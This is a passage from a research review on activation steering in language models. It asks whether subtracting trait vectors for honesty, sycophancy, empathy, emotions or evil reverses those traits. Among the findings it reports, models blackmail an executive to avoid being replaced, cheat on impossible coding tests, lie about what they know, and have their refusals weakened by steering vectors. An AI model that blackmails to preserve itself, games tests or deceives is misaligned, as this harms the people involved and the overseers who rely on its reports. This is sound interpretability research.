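*Rift* (2026) reports a different result for much the same subtraction. It took the average difference between lying and honest answers in small aligned models, then added it while the models answered factual questions they normally got right. To count as a lie, an answer had to contain a specific, plausible falsehood. None of the eight answers did, at any layer or strength. At moderate strength the models said they weren't sure instead of answering honestly or lying, although the same direction distinguished lies from honest answers well.

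Several differences could explain the conflict with Luikham. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the models in *Rift*. Luikham's prompts also supplied a scenario and often a reason to deceive, which gave the model material for a lie that a bare factual question doesn't provide. A judge's score for deceptiveness is also easier to raise than a count of specific false answers. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters.

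Sycophancy is a better-measured case of removal. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer, and subtracted it from Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They tested both models on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between an answer that matches it and one that doesn't. They presented each question in both answer orders because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A.

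They measured how often the model agreed, along with its log-odds of agreeing:

log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

A positive value means that the model prefers to agree. The coefficient was −2,000 on Gemma and −200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Change after subtracting the vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
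| Log-odds without steering | +1.01 | +3.00 |
| Change after subtracting the vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change with random vectors of the same size | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |

By these figures, after subtraction Gemma agreed with the user about 51% of the time and Qwen about 63%. The log-odds of agreement were still slightly positive on Gemma and clearly positive on Qwen. If users' opinions were unrelated to the model's own, a model that ignored them would agree roughly half the time, and a contrarian would agree much less often. Gemma therefore ended up near indifference, while Qwen still tended to agree with the user.

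Ten random vectors of the same size lowered Qwen's log-odds by more than half as much as the sycophancy vector did, and the sycophancy vector's effect was only about one standard deviation larger than their average. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of this effect may come from a general sensitivity to disturbance. The random vectors had much less effect on Gemma, so the direction itself seems to matter there.

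To check whether steering had made Qwen disagree with everything, the researchers gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. With the sycophancy vector subtracted, Qwen answered all 16 correctly and explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. Subtracting the vector had made it more candid about opinions without making it reject true claims. The check was small, though, and an AI reviewer graded the answers knowing which vector had produced each one. Unsteered Qwen also scored 16 out of 16, so the test could have detected a loss of accuracy but not a gain.

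Kelkar and colleagues also used vectors for whole roles, taken from Lu and colleagues' library, to try to change how readily the model agreed. Each vector is the model's average activation in a role minus its average activation as the default Assistant. Adding Skeptic, Devil's Advocate or Judge lowered Gemma's log-odds by between 0.52 and 0.71. Adding Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator raised them by an average of only 0.03, though the rise should have been similar in size to the drop if agreeing and challenging were two ends of one axis.

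Qwen's results are inconclusive. It already agreed 84% of the time, so there was little room for an increase, and with the Pacifist vector at +500 it only repeated a phrase about truth. Gemma's agreement had plenty of room to rise but didn't, which is harder to dismiss.

The geometry may explain why no mirror image appeared. On Gemma, the Judge vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the Peacekeeper vector, higher than with either of the other two critical roles. Because the role vectors share a reference, this means that both mostly move the model in the same direction, away from its default, not that judges and peacekeepers are alike. No role vector has a cosine with the sycophancy vector above 0.17 in absolute value.

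The sign of a role vector's effect on sycophancy differed between models. Adding the Scientist or Contrarian vector lowered sycophancy on Gemma, while subtracting the same vectors lowered it on Qwen.

### Some other trait

Most emotions, unlike honesty, have several possible opposites. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on stories about a character who feels it, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

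Vectors for emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarity. Pleasantness accounts for more of the variation among the emotion vectors than any other factor, but only 26%, and intensity accounts for roughly another 15%. The joy and sadness vectors therefore point in partly opposite directions but also differ in many other ways, so subtracting one isn't the same as adding the other.

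Judged by the words each vector directly promotes and suppresses, the reverse of happy is angry and the reverse of sad is excited. The "happy" vector suppresses words about anger most strongly, so subtracting it should favour anger over grief. The "sad" vector promotes "grief" and "tears" and suppresses "excited".

Steering had large effects on behaviour. In one test the model works as an email assistant, learns that a new system will soon replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final one noticed too often that it was in a test and never blackmailed anyone. The earlier snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations:

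| Vector | Added at 0.05 | Subtracted at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| calm | 0% | 66% |
| desperate | 72% | 0% |

Subtracting the "calm" vector appears to reverse the trait. The model panicked, wrote in capitals about being murdered, and decided on blackmail. At a steering strength of −0.1, it often emailed the whole company about the affair, which no longer counted as blackmail but was still harmful.

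A similar pattern appeared on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted at 0.1 and about 70% of the time with it added. With "calm", it cheated about 65% of the time when the vector was subtracted and close to 10% when it was added. In the example transcripts, the model cheated without any sign of emotion when "desperate" was added, but interrupted itself with "WAIT" in capitals when "calm" was subtracted.

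"Nervous" is an exception to the pattern. Subtracting it increased blackmail, whereas adding "calm" stopped it, so removing nervousness did not have the same effect as adding calm. With "nervous" subtracted, the model's responses were confident, expressed few moral reservations and described its use of leverage as excellent strategy. In unsteered runs, its responses showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead, so the nervous vector may represent some of that hesitation. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so the pleasantness of an emotion doesn't determine its effect on blackmail.

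Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how the model responds to users who insist on doubtful claims. Subtracting "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it less sycophantic but also harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. With "loving" subtracted at 0.1, the model raised much the same objections as usual but more bluntly, which resembles candour. With "calm" subtracted, it went beyond candour, swearing at the user and demanding that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

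Subtracting one part of a trait can also affect other parts. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided empathy into emotional reactions ("that sounds painful"), interpretations of the person's situation, and explorations, which are questions that invite the person to say more. For each part, they subtracted the average for replies that lacked it from the average for replies that had it. This contrast is unipolar, so the reversed vector points towards indifference, not cruelty. A classifier scored each part from 0 to 2.

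| Part of empathy | Model | Unsteered score | Change at −1 | Change at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | −0.215 | +0.080 |
| Emotional reactions | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.135 | −0.255 | +0.100 |
| Emotional reactions | Mistral-7B | 1.030 | −0.290 | +0.120 |
| Explorations | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.150 | −0.110 | +0.570 |
| Explorations | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.320 | −0.020 | +0.120 |
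| Explorations | Mistral-7B | 0.020 | −0.010 | +0.050 |

Subtracting the explorations vector also raised interpretations, by 0.32 on Llama and 0.26 on Mistral. The model asked fewer questions and told people more about what it thought they were going through. The two vectors have cosines between −0.45 and −0.53, so subtracting one kind of empathy partly adds the other.

*Persona Vectors in Games* reports that Chen and colleagues observed that steering towards a trait usually works better than steering away from it. In the table, that holds for explorations but not for emotional reactions, where subtraction had more than twice the effect of addition. The obvious difference is that the unsteered models already expressed a good deal of emotional concern but asked few questions. Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy, hallucination and evil, and at least evil is rare in an ordinary assistant.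 Their result may therefore come partly from how much of each trait the unsteered model already showed.

Cadile derived an empathy vector by contrasting prompts that told the model to prioritise human wellbeing with prompts that told it to prioritise efficiency at its task, rather than with prompts for the absence or opposite of empathy. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins when it sees somebody being harassed. With the vector subtracted at −10, Qwen2.5-7B noted the harassment and kept collecting coins. This response was callous in putting the task first, but it showed no wish to hurt anyone. Cadile suspects that the vector measures the absence of task focus more than the presence of empathy.

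The same problem probably affects personality vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work which found that Big Five steering directions aren't geometrically independent, so subtracting one trait is likely to shift others.

In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), subtracting a direction for knowledge made a model deny knowing answers that it still gave when checked separately, which is a kind of lie. On one set of questions, these false denials rose from 5% to 70% at a coefficient of −4 and to 17 out of 20 at −8. Random directions raised them by at most 10 percentage points at ±4. Adding the knowledge direction had no usable effect.

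In another small test, *The Geometry of Lies* steered a model that had learned to keep a gender secret. Both adding and subtracting a knowledge direction made the model reveal the secret more often than a random direction did. The paper calls the result suggestive because the test used only one random direction and 20 items per condition. If the result holds up, reversing this vector doesn't reverse its effect.

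### Breakdown

When Cadile subtracted the empathy vector from Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to drop its safety restrictions, it produced empty answers, scraps of code and the word "move" over and over, rather than callous replies. Adding the vector worked 94.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini stayed coherent even at ±20. Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but only one of the three models broke down and they also differ in architecture, so we can't tell whether training or architecture was responsible.

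*Steering at the Source* (2026) found the opposite asymmetry when it applied persona vectors to Qwen2.5-7B. Its negative examples came from neutral prompts. Subtracting the vectors made the answers more neutral, and they lost coherence only when the steering was excessive. Adding the vectors damaged the text sooner and more steeply. This makes sense if neutral answers are close to what the model normally writes and extreme personas are not.

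Steering too strongly can also weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout.

Breakdown is easy to mistake for removal of a trait, because gibberish scores low for almost any trait, including sycophancy, generosity and deception. When Kelkar and colleagues added a random vector to Qwen at ten times their usual dose, all 16 of its answers to the factual claims were repetitive nonsense. By a simple count of agreement, the model would have looked very independent. Coherence scores catch the worst cases, and comparisons with random vectors of the same size help to catch the rest. Many of the experiments above report only one of these checks.

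Averages can hide failures as well, since a vector that lowers a trait overall may raise it on particular prompts.

### Subtracting evil and subtracting good

Evil is the trait that readers most often connect with the Waluigi effect, but subtracting the evil vector from an ordinary assistant is a poor test of that effect. The assistant is already harmless, so its evil score would be close to 0 and could hardly fall further. An unchanged score wouldn't show whether the subtraction suppresses evil or does nothing.

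When something such as a malicious prompt or harmful fine-tuning has already made a model behave badly, researchers can subtract an evil vector and see whether the bad behaviour goes away. Luikham ran a similar test by subtracting a deception vector from a model that had been instructed to deceive. Subtracting the evil vector from a harmless model can still reveal side effects. The model might start refusing innocent requests, lose some of the assertiveness that a villain shares with a good adviser, or write worse text. None of these results would show that an evil character is close to the model's normal one, because subtraction pushes the model away from evil.

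The Waluigi inference concerns the other operation, subtracting good from a good model. With a bipolar contrast, this is the same as adding evil. If the steered model then behaves badly, the result shows that the model can represent evil and act on it, but not that the evil came from reversing the good, because the researchers put examples of evil into the vector.

A vector that contrasts good with indifference would be a better test. Subtracting it might leave a model that follows instructions without caring who gets hurt, or one that goes out of its way to hurt people, and only the second is a reversal. But the negative examples are hard to get. Chen and colleagues' method requires negative examples to score below 50 for the trait, and the model's ordinary answers would probably score well above 50 for goodness. Researchers would have to prompt for something worse, and if the prompt produced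 malice instead of indifference, the vector would again contrast good with evil.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) supports the idea that the starting point matters. Its audit of open-weight models with persona vectors found that their default traits follow their training, while steering mainly amplifies departures from those defaults. It concludes that traits are better described as a map than as a slider. For a harmless assistant, adding evil and subtracting good are both departures from the default, while subtracting evil mostly pushes the model further in the direction training has already taken it. Adding evil should therefore have a large effect and subtracting it a small one, whether or not evil is the reverse of good.

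## How often the sign of a vector predicts the direction of its effect

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can move the right way while many of the prompts move the wrong way. Suppose researchers test an honesty vector on ten questions and measure how it changes the log-odds of the honest answer. Adding it raises the log-odds by 2 on six questions and lowers them by 1 on the other four. If subtracting it does exactly the opposite on each question, the results are:

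| | Six questions | Four questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | +2 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Vector subtracted | −2 | +1 | −0.8 |

Subtracting the honesty vector makes the model more honest on four of the ten questions, even though the averages look like a perfect reversal. A vector that moved the result on every question by 0.8 would produce the same averages.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

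Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this problem anti-steerability in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. To make each vector, they took the average activation at the answer letter for answers that show the trait and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They then steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and, for each input, fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait. An input is anti-steerable if this line slopes downwards, which means that raising the coefficient tends to make that answer less likely. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

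An upward slope doesn't guarantee a reversal either. The line also slopes upwards if adding the vector raises the log-odds and subtracting it does nothing.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the same Llama model on 36 datasets. They used 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it, with a coefficient of 1. About a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the trait would move roughly half of the inputs each way, so on the worst datasets the sign of the vector predicted the direction no better than chance. Changing the format of the training prompts didn't help much, as the share of inputs that moved the wrong way stayed between 29% and 43% across seven formats.

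*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A coefficient of 8 worked on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Tan and colleagues traced some of the variation to the answer format. They had randomised whether A or B was the trait answer, so the vector shouldn't simply have represented a letter. But the model was easier to steer towards B on a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and towards A on one about self-awareness. The letter, or whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation between inputs for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

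### When the examples disagree

A difference of means is also the average of the differences between paired examples:

v = mean(dᵢ), where dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

v is a good summary of the dᵢ if they all point roughly the same way, but otherwise it can point away from some of them. Suppose that, along some line, the honest answer lies 2 units to the right of the dishonest one for six questions and 1 unit to the left for the other four. The average difference is 0.8 units to the right, so adding v moves the last four questions away from their honest answers. This could produce the wrong-way effects in the table above.

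Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and fewer inputs showed the opposite of the intended effect.

Separation between the two sets of activations also predicted success. They projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

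where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages on that line and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 units apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and with bell-shaped distributions only about 2% of positive examples fall on the negative side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. The vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it says much less about any particular input.

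Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which fell to 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

To find out why, they built artificial activations that contained a known trait direction mixed with other features. The same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means recovered the known direction. This suggests that poorly separated examples produce a vector that points in the wrong direction. In real models, the cause is more likely to be something systematic, such as wording that regularly accompanies the trait, than a shortage of examples. Braun and colleagues found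 that vectors made from 200 to 500 examples barely change when researchers draw new examples.

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) goes further and concludes that a single direction is too simple for behaviours that models represent non-linearly. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also fit a case where the trait does have a direction but the examples of it were badly chosen.

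### The 50-behaviour study

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the gap separating a vector's positive and negative examples and the average trait score under steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. They made each vector from five encouraging and five discouraging prompts, combined with 20 questions, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100.

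The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures. Bas and Novak used the raw gap, while the other two studies divided it by the spread of the examples. When Bas and Novak added training examples, the gap shrank but steering improved, which suggests that part of the raw gap was noise. They also measured the outcome as a trait score under steering, which includes whatever the model would have shown anyway, while the other studies used steerability, which measures only the change.

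The scores for four of the categories, with ordinary prompting for comparison, were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on single traits but much worse on whole characters. Bas and Novak argue that this is because a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as Curie's biography. But in their separate test of coefficients, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, so the ranking isn't entirely stable.

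Steering also produced much less coherent text than prompting, with an average coherence score of 49.3 compared with about 88. The score of 90.8 for personality shows that adding those vectors works, but subtraction wasn't tested because all of the coefficients were positive.

### Vectors with the wrong sign

In the cases so far, the vector pointed the right way on average. A vector can also point the wrong way for the whole dataset, even when it separates the examples almost perfectly. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) made vectors for individual attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. They used three models and five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), refusal and truthfulness.

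In all 15 combinations, some heads had a vector that suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One wealth-seeking vector on Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time, yet adding more of it lowered the model's wealth-seeking score further.

A direction can register that a trait is present without producing the trait, and later layers may respond to it by producing the opposite behaviour. Similarly, a thermostat's reading is high when the room is warm, but artificially raising the reading switches the heating off and makes the room colder. Torop and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they added inverted vectors. Before the model had written anything, activations in later heads tended to move towards those for examples without the concept. The direction of this movement distinguished inverted vectors from normal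 ones 81% of the time.

Because they searched for the strongest inverted heads, the 15 out of 15 result doesn't show how common such heads are. But in a method that steers many heads at once, flipping the heads that their test marked as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, so wrong signs are common enough to matter in practice.

The same problem appears in ordinary vectors for a whole layer. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) made vectors from 20 pairs of examples for each of four tasks: positive sentiment, honest disagreement (the opposite of sycophancy), respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at three layers per task, 36 conditions in all, with 100 prompts per task and ten coefficients from 0.25 to 5. Vectors had the wrong sign at most of the tested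 layers for honest disagreement on all three models, for refusal on Qwen and Llama, and for respectful replies on Llama, but not for sentiment on any model.

Their measure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. They took the probability of a first word that signals the desired answer, such as "Actually" for disagreement, and subtracted the probability of one that signals the undesired answer. Their formula counts an input as steered the wrong way if this difference is negative, even if it was more negative before steering. With random vectors, 60% to 86% of inputs counted as steered the wrong way in most conditions. Some of the values with the wrong sign were also close to zero, such as −0.028 for honest disagreement on Mistral.

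The results for complete answers are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline. Adding the refusal vector lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, and Llama's from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

### Small components with large effects

Azizi and colleagues attribute the wrong signs to the model being more sensitive to some directions than others. They define a loss, L(v) = −log p(target word), which is low when the steering vector v makes the desired first word likely. The second derivatives of L with respect to v form a matrix, and its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. A small change to v along one of these directions can alter the output a lot. In every condition, the curvature in the sharpest direction was at least 50 times that in the flattest.

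On this explanation, the difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including wording and format. Some of these differences lie along the sharp directions, where later layers amplify them by amounts that vary from input to input. If the wording is associated with the opposite behaviour, the amplified part can outweigh the rest of the vector and reverse its effect.

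The sharp part makes up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing it leaves a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, but the new vector did better in all 25 conditions in which Azizi and colleagues compared complete answers. So two vectors that point in almost the same direction can have very different effects. The link between wording and the wrong sign is less certain, because they infer it from the mathematics and didn't vary the wording to test it.

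### Why flipping the sign isn't always a repair

If a vector merely had the wrong sign, subtracting it would fix the problem. Azizi and colleagues tried this for refusal:

| | Qwen, layer 10 | Llama, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78% | 62% |
| Vector added | 44% | 24% |
| Vector subtracted | 68% | 38% |

Both signs lowered refusal. To see what this means for reversal, suppose that a coefficient c changes behaviour by

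change(c) = ac + bc²

The first term changes sign with c, but the second is the same for c and −c. If b is zero, the response is a straight line, and subtracting the vector has an equal and opposite effect to adding it. On Qwen the changes were −34 and −10 points, so the part that depends on the sign is 12 points and the part that doesn't is 22. On Llama the two parts are 7 and 31 points. In both models, most of the effect was the same for either sign.

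Some of this may come from damage to the text. The coefficient was 5, the highest they used, and they detected refusals mainly by looking for typical phrases, which a garbled answer might lack. But adding and subtracting a vector can shift behavior in the same direction even when the text is readable. In the economic games described earlier, offers rose both when researchers added the altruism vector and when they strongly subtracted it.

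When the coefficient is very large, the effect no longer has a meaningful direction. In a theoretical model from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the output can collapse onto a few tokens or stop depending on the prompt beyond some strength. A fair test of reversal therefore needs several coefficients on each side of zero, all small enough to avoid both failures.

### Many vectors with the same effect

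Even a vector that works in both directions may not be the only honesty axis. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't single out one vector. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change = αJv

where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each activation entry on each output score. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any amount of v₀ produces a different vector with the same effect.

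Suppose vectors have two dimensions and only the first affects the output. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is −0.6. The vector (−1, 2) has the opposite effect to (1, 2), although their cosine similarity is +0.6.

This doesn't rule out reversal, because subtracting either of the two equivalent vectors reverses the effect they share. But the sign of the cosine between two trait vectors doesn't determine whether their effects on behaviour are opposite.

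Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed classifiers' trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar scores.

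These experiments provide weaker evidence than the algebra. Two vectors will also get similar scores if neither does much. When the researchers looked at the raw output scores instead, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved Qwen's scores about as far as adding the steering vector did, so the perpendicular direction had a substantial effect. The proof also requires directions that have no effect on any prompt, and the researchers don't verify that the inactive directions they estimated meet this condition.

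There is better evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect. Braun and colleagues' seven prompt formats produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines as low as 0.07, yet the vectors steered about equally well. Azizi and colleagues tested a refusal direction from earlier research on Qwen. It had a cosine of 0.01 with their own vector, and it made the model refuse every time. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, the most accurate vector for one self-awareness dataset came from a corrigibility dataset and had a cosine of −0.42 with the self-awareness dataset's own vector.

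A difference of means describes how the model's average activations differ between the two sets of examples, but it isn't the one direction that controls the trait.

### Which traits pass

No trait has passed all of these checks, but sentiment comes closest. It reverses well on average, and it was the only one of Azizi and colleagues' four tasks without inverted vectors. A model's willingness to accept neutral changes to its goals also did well in Tan and colleagues' tests, where the inputs formed a single cluster around a high slope. Myopia did badly, and its inputs formed two clusters that responded differently.

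For honesty and sycophancy, whether the sign predicts the effect depends on the vector. Subtracting Luikham's deception vector made nearly all tested answers honest, but Torop and colleagues found inverted truthfulness heads in all three of their models. Subtracting a sycophancy vector made Gemma agree with users less often, but Azizi and colleagues' vectors for honest disagreement had the wrong sign on every model. Gemma's vector came from about a hundred times as many examples as theirs, which may partly explain the difference.

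Evil is harder to check. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples that the recipe needs. The researchers instead took a vector from a version of the model already fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original. The evil score reached an average of 62 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 49, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all.

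The effect of reversing vectors for the default Assistant's virtues is mostly untested. The same audit added vectors for traits such as trustworthiness and patience but never subtracted them.

If a trait has no coherent axis, steering can't support the claim that reversing the vector's sign produces the opposite trait. The opposite may still be easy to reach with a prompt, but the reversed vector isn't evidence of that. Partial failures matter too, because a character has to show its traits fairly consistently. If each of five reversed vectors shifted its trait the right way on two-thirds of inputs, independently of the others, all five traits would shift the right way on only about 13% of inputs.

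## Whether opposite ends of one axis are near each other

Even if subtracting an honesty vector reliably turns an honest model into a dishonest one, the vector alone doesn't show that the two characters are near each other, which the Waluigi inference requires. The two ends of an axis are the points farthest apart on it, so opposite characters can be near each other only if they are alike in nearly every other way.

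### Distance, direction and the choice of centre

Imagine a model whose activations have only two coordinates. The first is honesty, and the second stands for everything that an honest doctor and a dishonest doctor share, such as fluent English and medical knowledge. The honest doctor is at (2, 10) and the dishonest one at (−2, 10). Their cosine similarity is

(2 × (−2) + 10 × 10) / (√104 × √104) = 96/104 ≈ 0.92

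which makes them look almost identical. But their average is (0, 10), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), whose cosine is −1. From a centre at (0, 8), the cosine is 0. The doctors are the same in all three cases.

The straight-line distance between the honest doctor and the dishonest doctor is 4 wherever the centre is, because subtracting the same point from both doesn't change it. Whether 4 is near depends on how far other characters typically are from the honest doctor. The dishonest doctor is a close neighbour if the others are typically 6 away, but not if they are typically 3 away. Cosine changes with the centre, so a claim of nearness based on cosine also needs to state which centre it uses.

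Cosine and distance can also rank characters differently. A character at (2, 16) is 6 away from the honest doctor, which is farther than the dishonest doctor, but its cosine with the honest doctor is above 0.99. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found this conflict when correlating activation distances with how evil a fine-tuned model's answers were. For a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on insecure code, straight-line distance and cosine distance gave correlations of opposite sign, because the length of the activations also varied with evilness. The conflict didn't appear for a Gemma model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

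Some distance measures make opposites neighbours by definition. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computes the distance between two persona vectors as 1 − |cosine|, which ignores the sign, so two exactly opposite vectors are at distance zero. This suits the paper's aim of checking whether the vectors for different personas lie along different lines.

### How many traits can flip

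A rough calculation shows when a character's opposite should be nearer to it than an unrelated character is. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) prompted three models to play about 2,000 characters and estimated that the resulting activations vary along 15 to 23 independent directions. The calculation assumes 20 directions, each treated as a trait, and assumes that the traits are independent and equally variable. The average character is at zero, and each trait has a typical size of 1.

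The squared distance between two unrelated characters then averages 2 per trait, or 40 across all 20 traits, which is a distance of about 6.3. Flipping one trait from +1 to −1 moves a character by only 2, so it stays much nearer to the original than an unrelated character would be. Each flipped trait adds 4 to the squared distance, so flipping 10 traits moves the character as far away as an unrelated one, and flipping all 20 moves it farther, to a distance of about 8.9.

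This favours an evil twin who keeps the hero's intelligence, knowledge and manner of speaking but has reversed morals over a character with every trait multiplied by −1. However, the twin's distance from the hero also depends on how extreme the flipped trait is. If a character is 3 units above average in goodness, flipping goodness alone moves it 6 units, while its average distance to a stranger is about 6.9. An unusually good character is therefore fairly far from its evil twin even if nothing else changes.

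Real traits aren't independent or equally variable, so this calculation can't show how near any actual pair is.

### Why opposites might share structure

Research on words gives one reason to expect opposites to be close. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) measured how similar the contexts are in which two words occur. Opposites scored much higher than random pairs, and also higher than near-synonyms. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) explains that a writer can usually swap a word for its opposite. For example, both "hot" and "cold" can describe coffee or weather.

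Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words. The classic methods compute them from the contexts in which words occur, and because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, their vectors are close together. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large graph of Turkish synonyms, cites later work that found the same problem in embeddings from transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

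Heroes and villains also appear in the same stories and talk about the same events, so opposite characters could be near each other. But the analogy is loose, because a word vector summarises the text around a word, while a persona's activations come from text the character itself writes. An honest doctor and a dishonest doctor may face the same patient but will give different answers, so a model that hardly distinguished the two couldn't play either well.

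Another reason comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which trained very small networks to store four features in two dimensions. The networks stored features that always occurred together at right angles and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Two features that are never active at the same time can save space by sharing a line, with one taking the positive half and the other the negative half.

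*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found pairs of this kind in a toy network, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. It then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features. The autoencoder learned one direction for each pair, which matched one feature and, when reversed, the other.

The features in these pairs only had to rarely occur together, as is mostly true of tax law and cats, so they didn't need to have opposite meanings. Two features at opposite ends of a line are also as far apart as vectors of their length can be. The research on words suggests that opposites are a short distance apart, while the toy networks suggest only that one is easy to describe given the other. Both can be true of the same pair, as with the two doctors, who share a large coordinate and have opposite values on a small one.

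There is some evidence of shared axes in full-sized language models. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) recorded the values of one of the neurons it had selected as controlling agreeableness. They were mostly above zero when the model was agreeable and mostly below zero when it was disagreeable, but the disagreeable values were closer to zero, so the two weren't mirror images. This evidence comes from a single neuron, which was chosen because it tracks the trait.

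### How much the two poles overlap

Subtracting one average from another can't show whether two poles share anything besides the axis between them. Conceptors give a fuller picture. A conceptor is a matrix that filters activations. It keeps the directions along which a set of examples is strongly active and shrinks the rest. If r is the average squared activation along a direction and λ is a constant that the researcher chooses, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

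r / (r + λ)

With λ = 1, a direction with r = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with r = 0.1 keeps about 9%.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, published in May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the ten leading directions of different sets of sentences on two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen 2.5 model. Their measure of overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the columns of U and V are the k leading directions of the two sets. It is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if their directions are all perpendicular.

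| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two poles of the same concept | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Sentiment and depression | 0.34 |
| Political leaning and depression | 0.20 |
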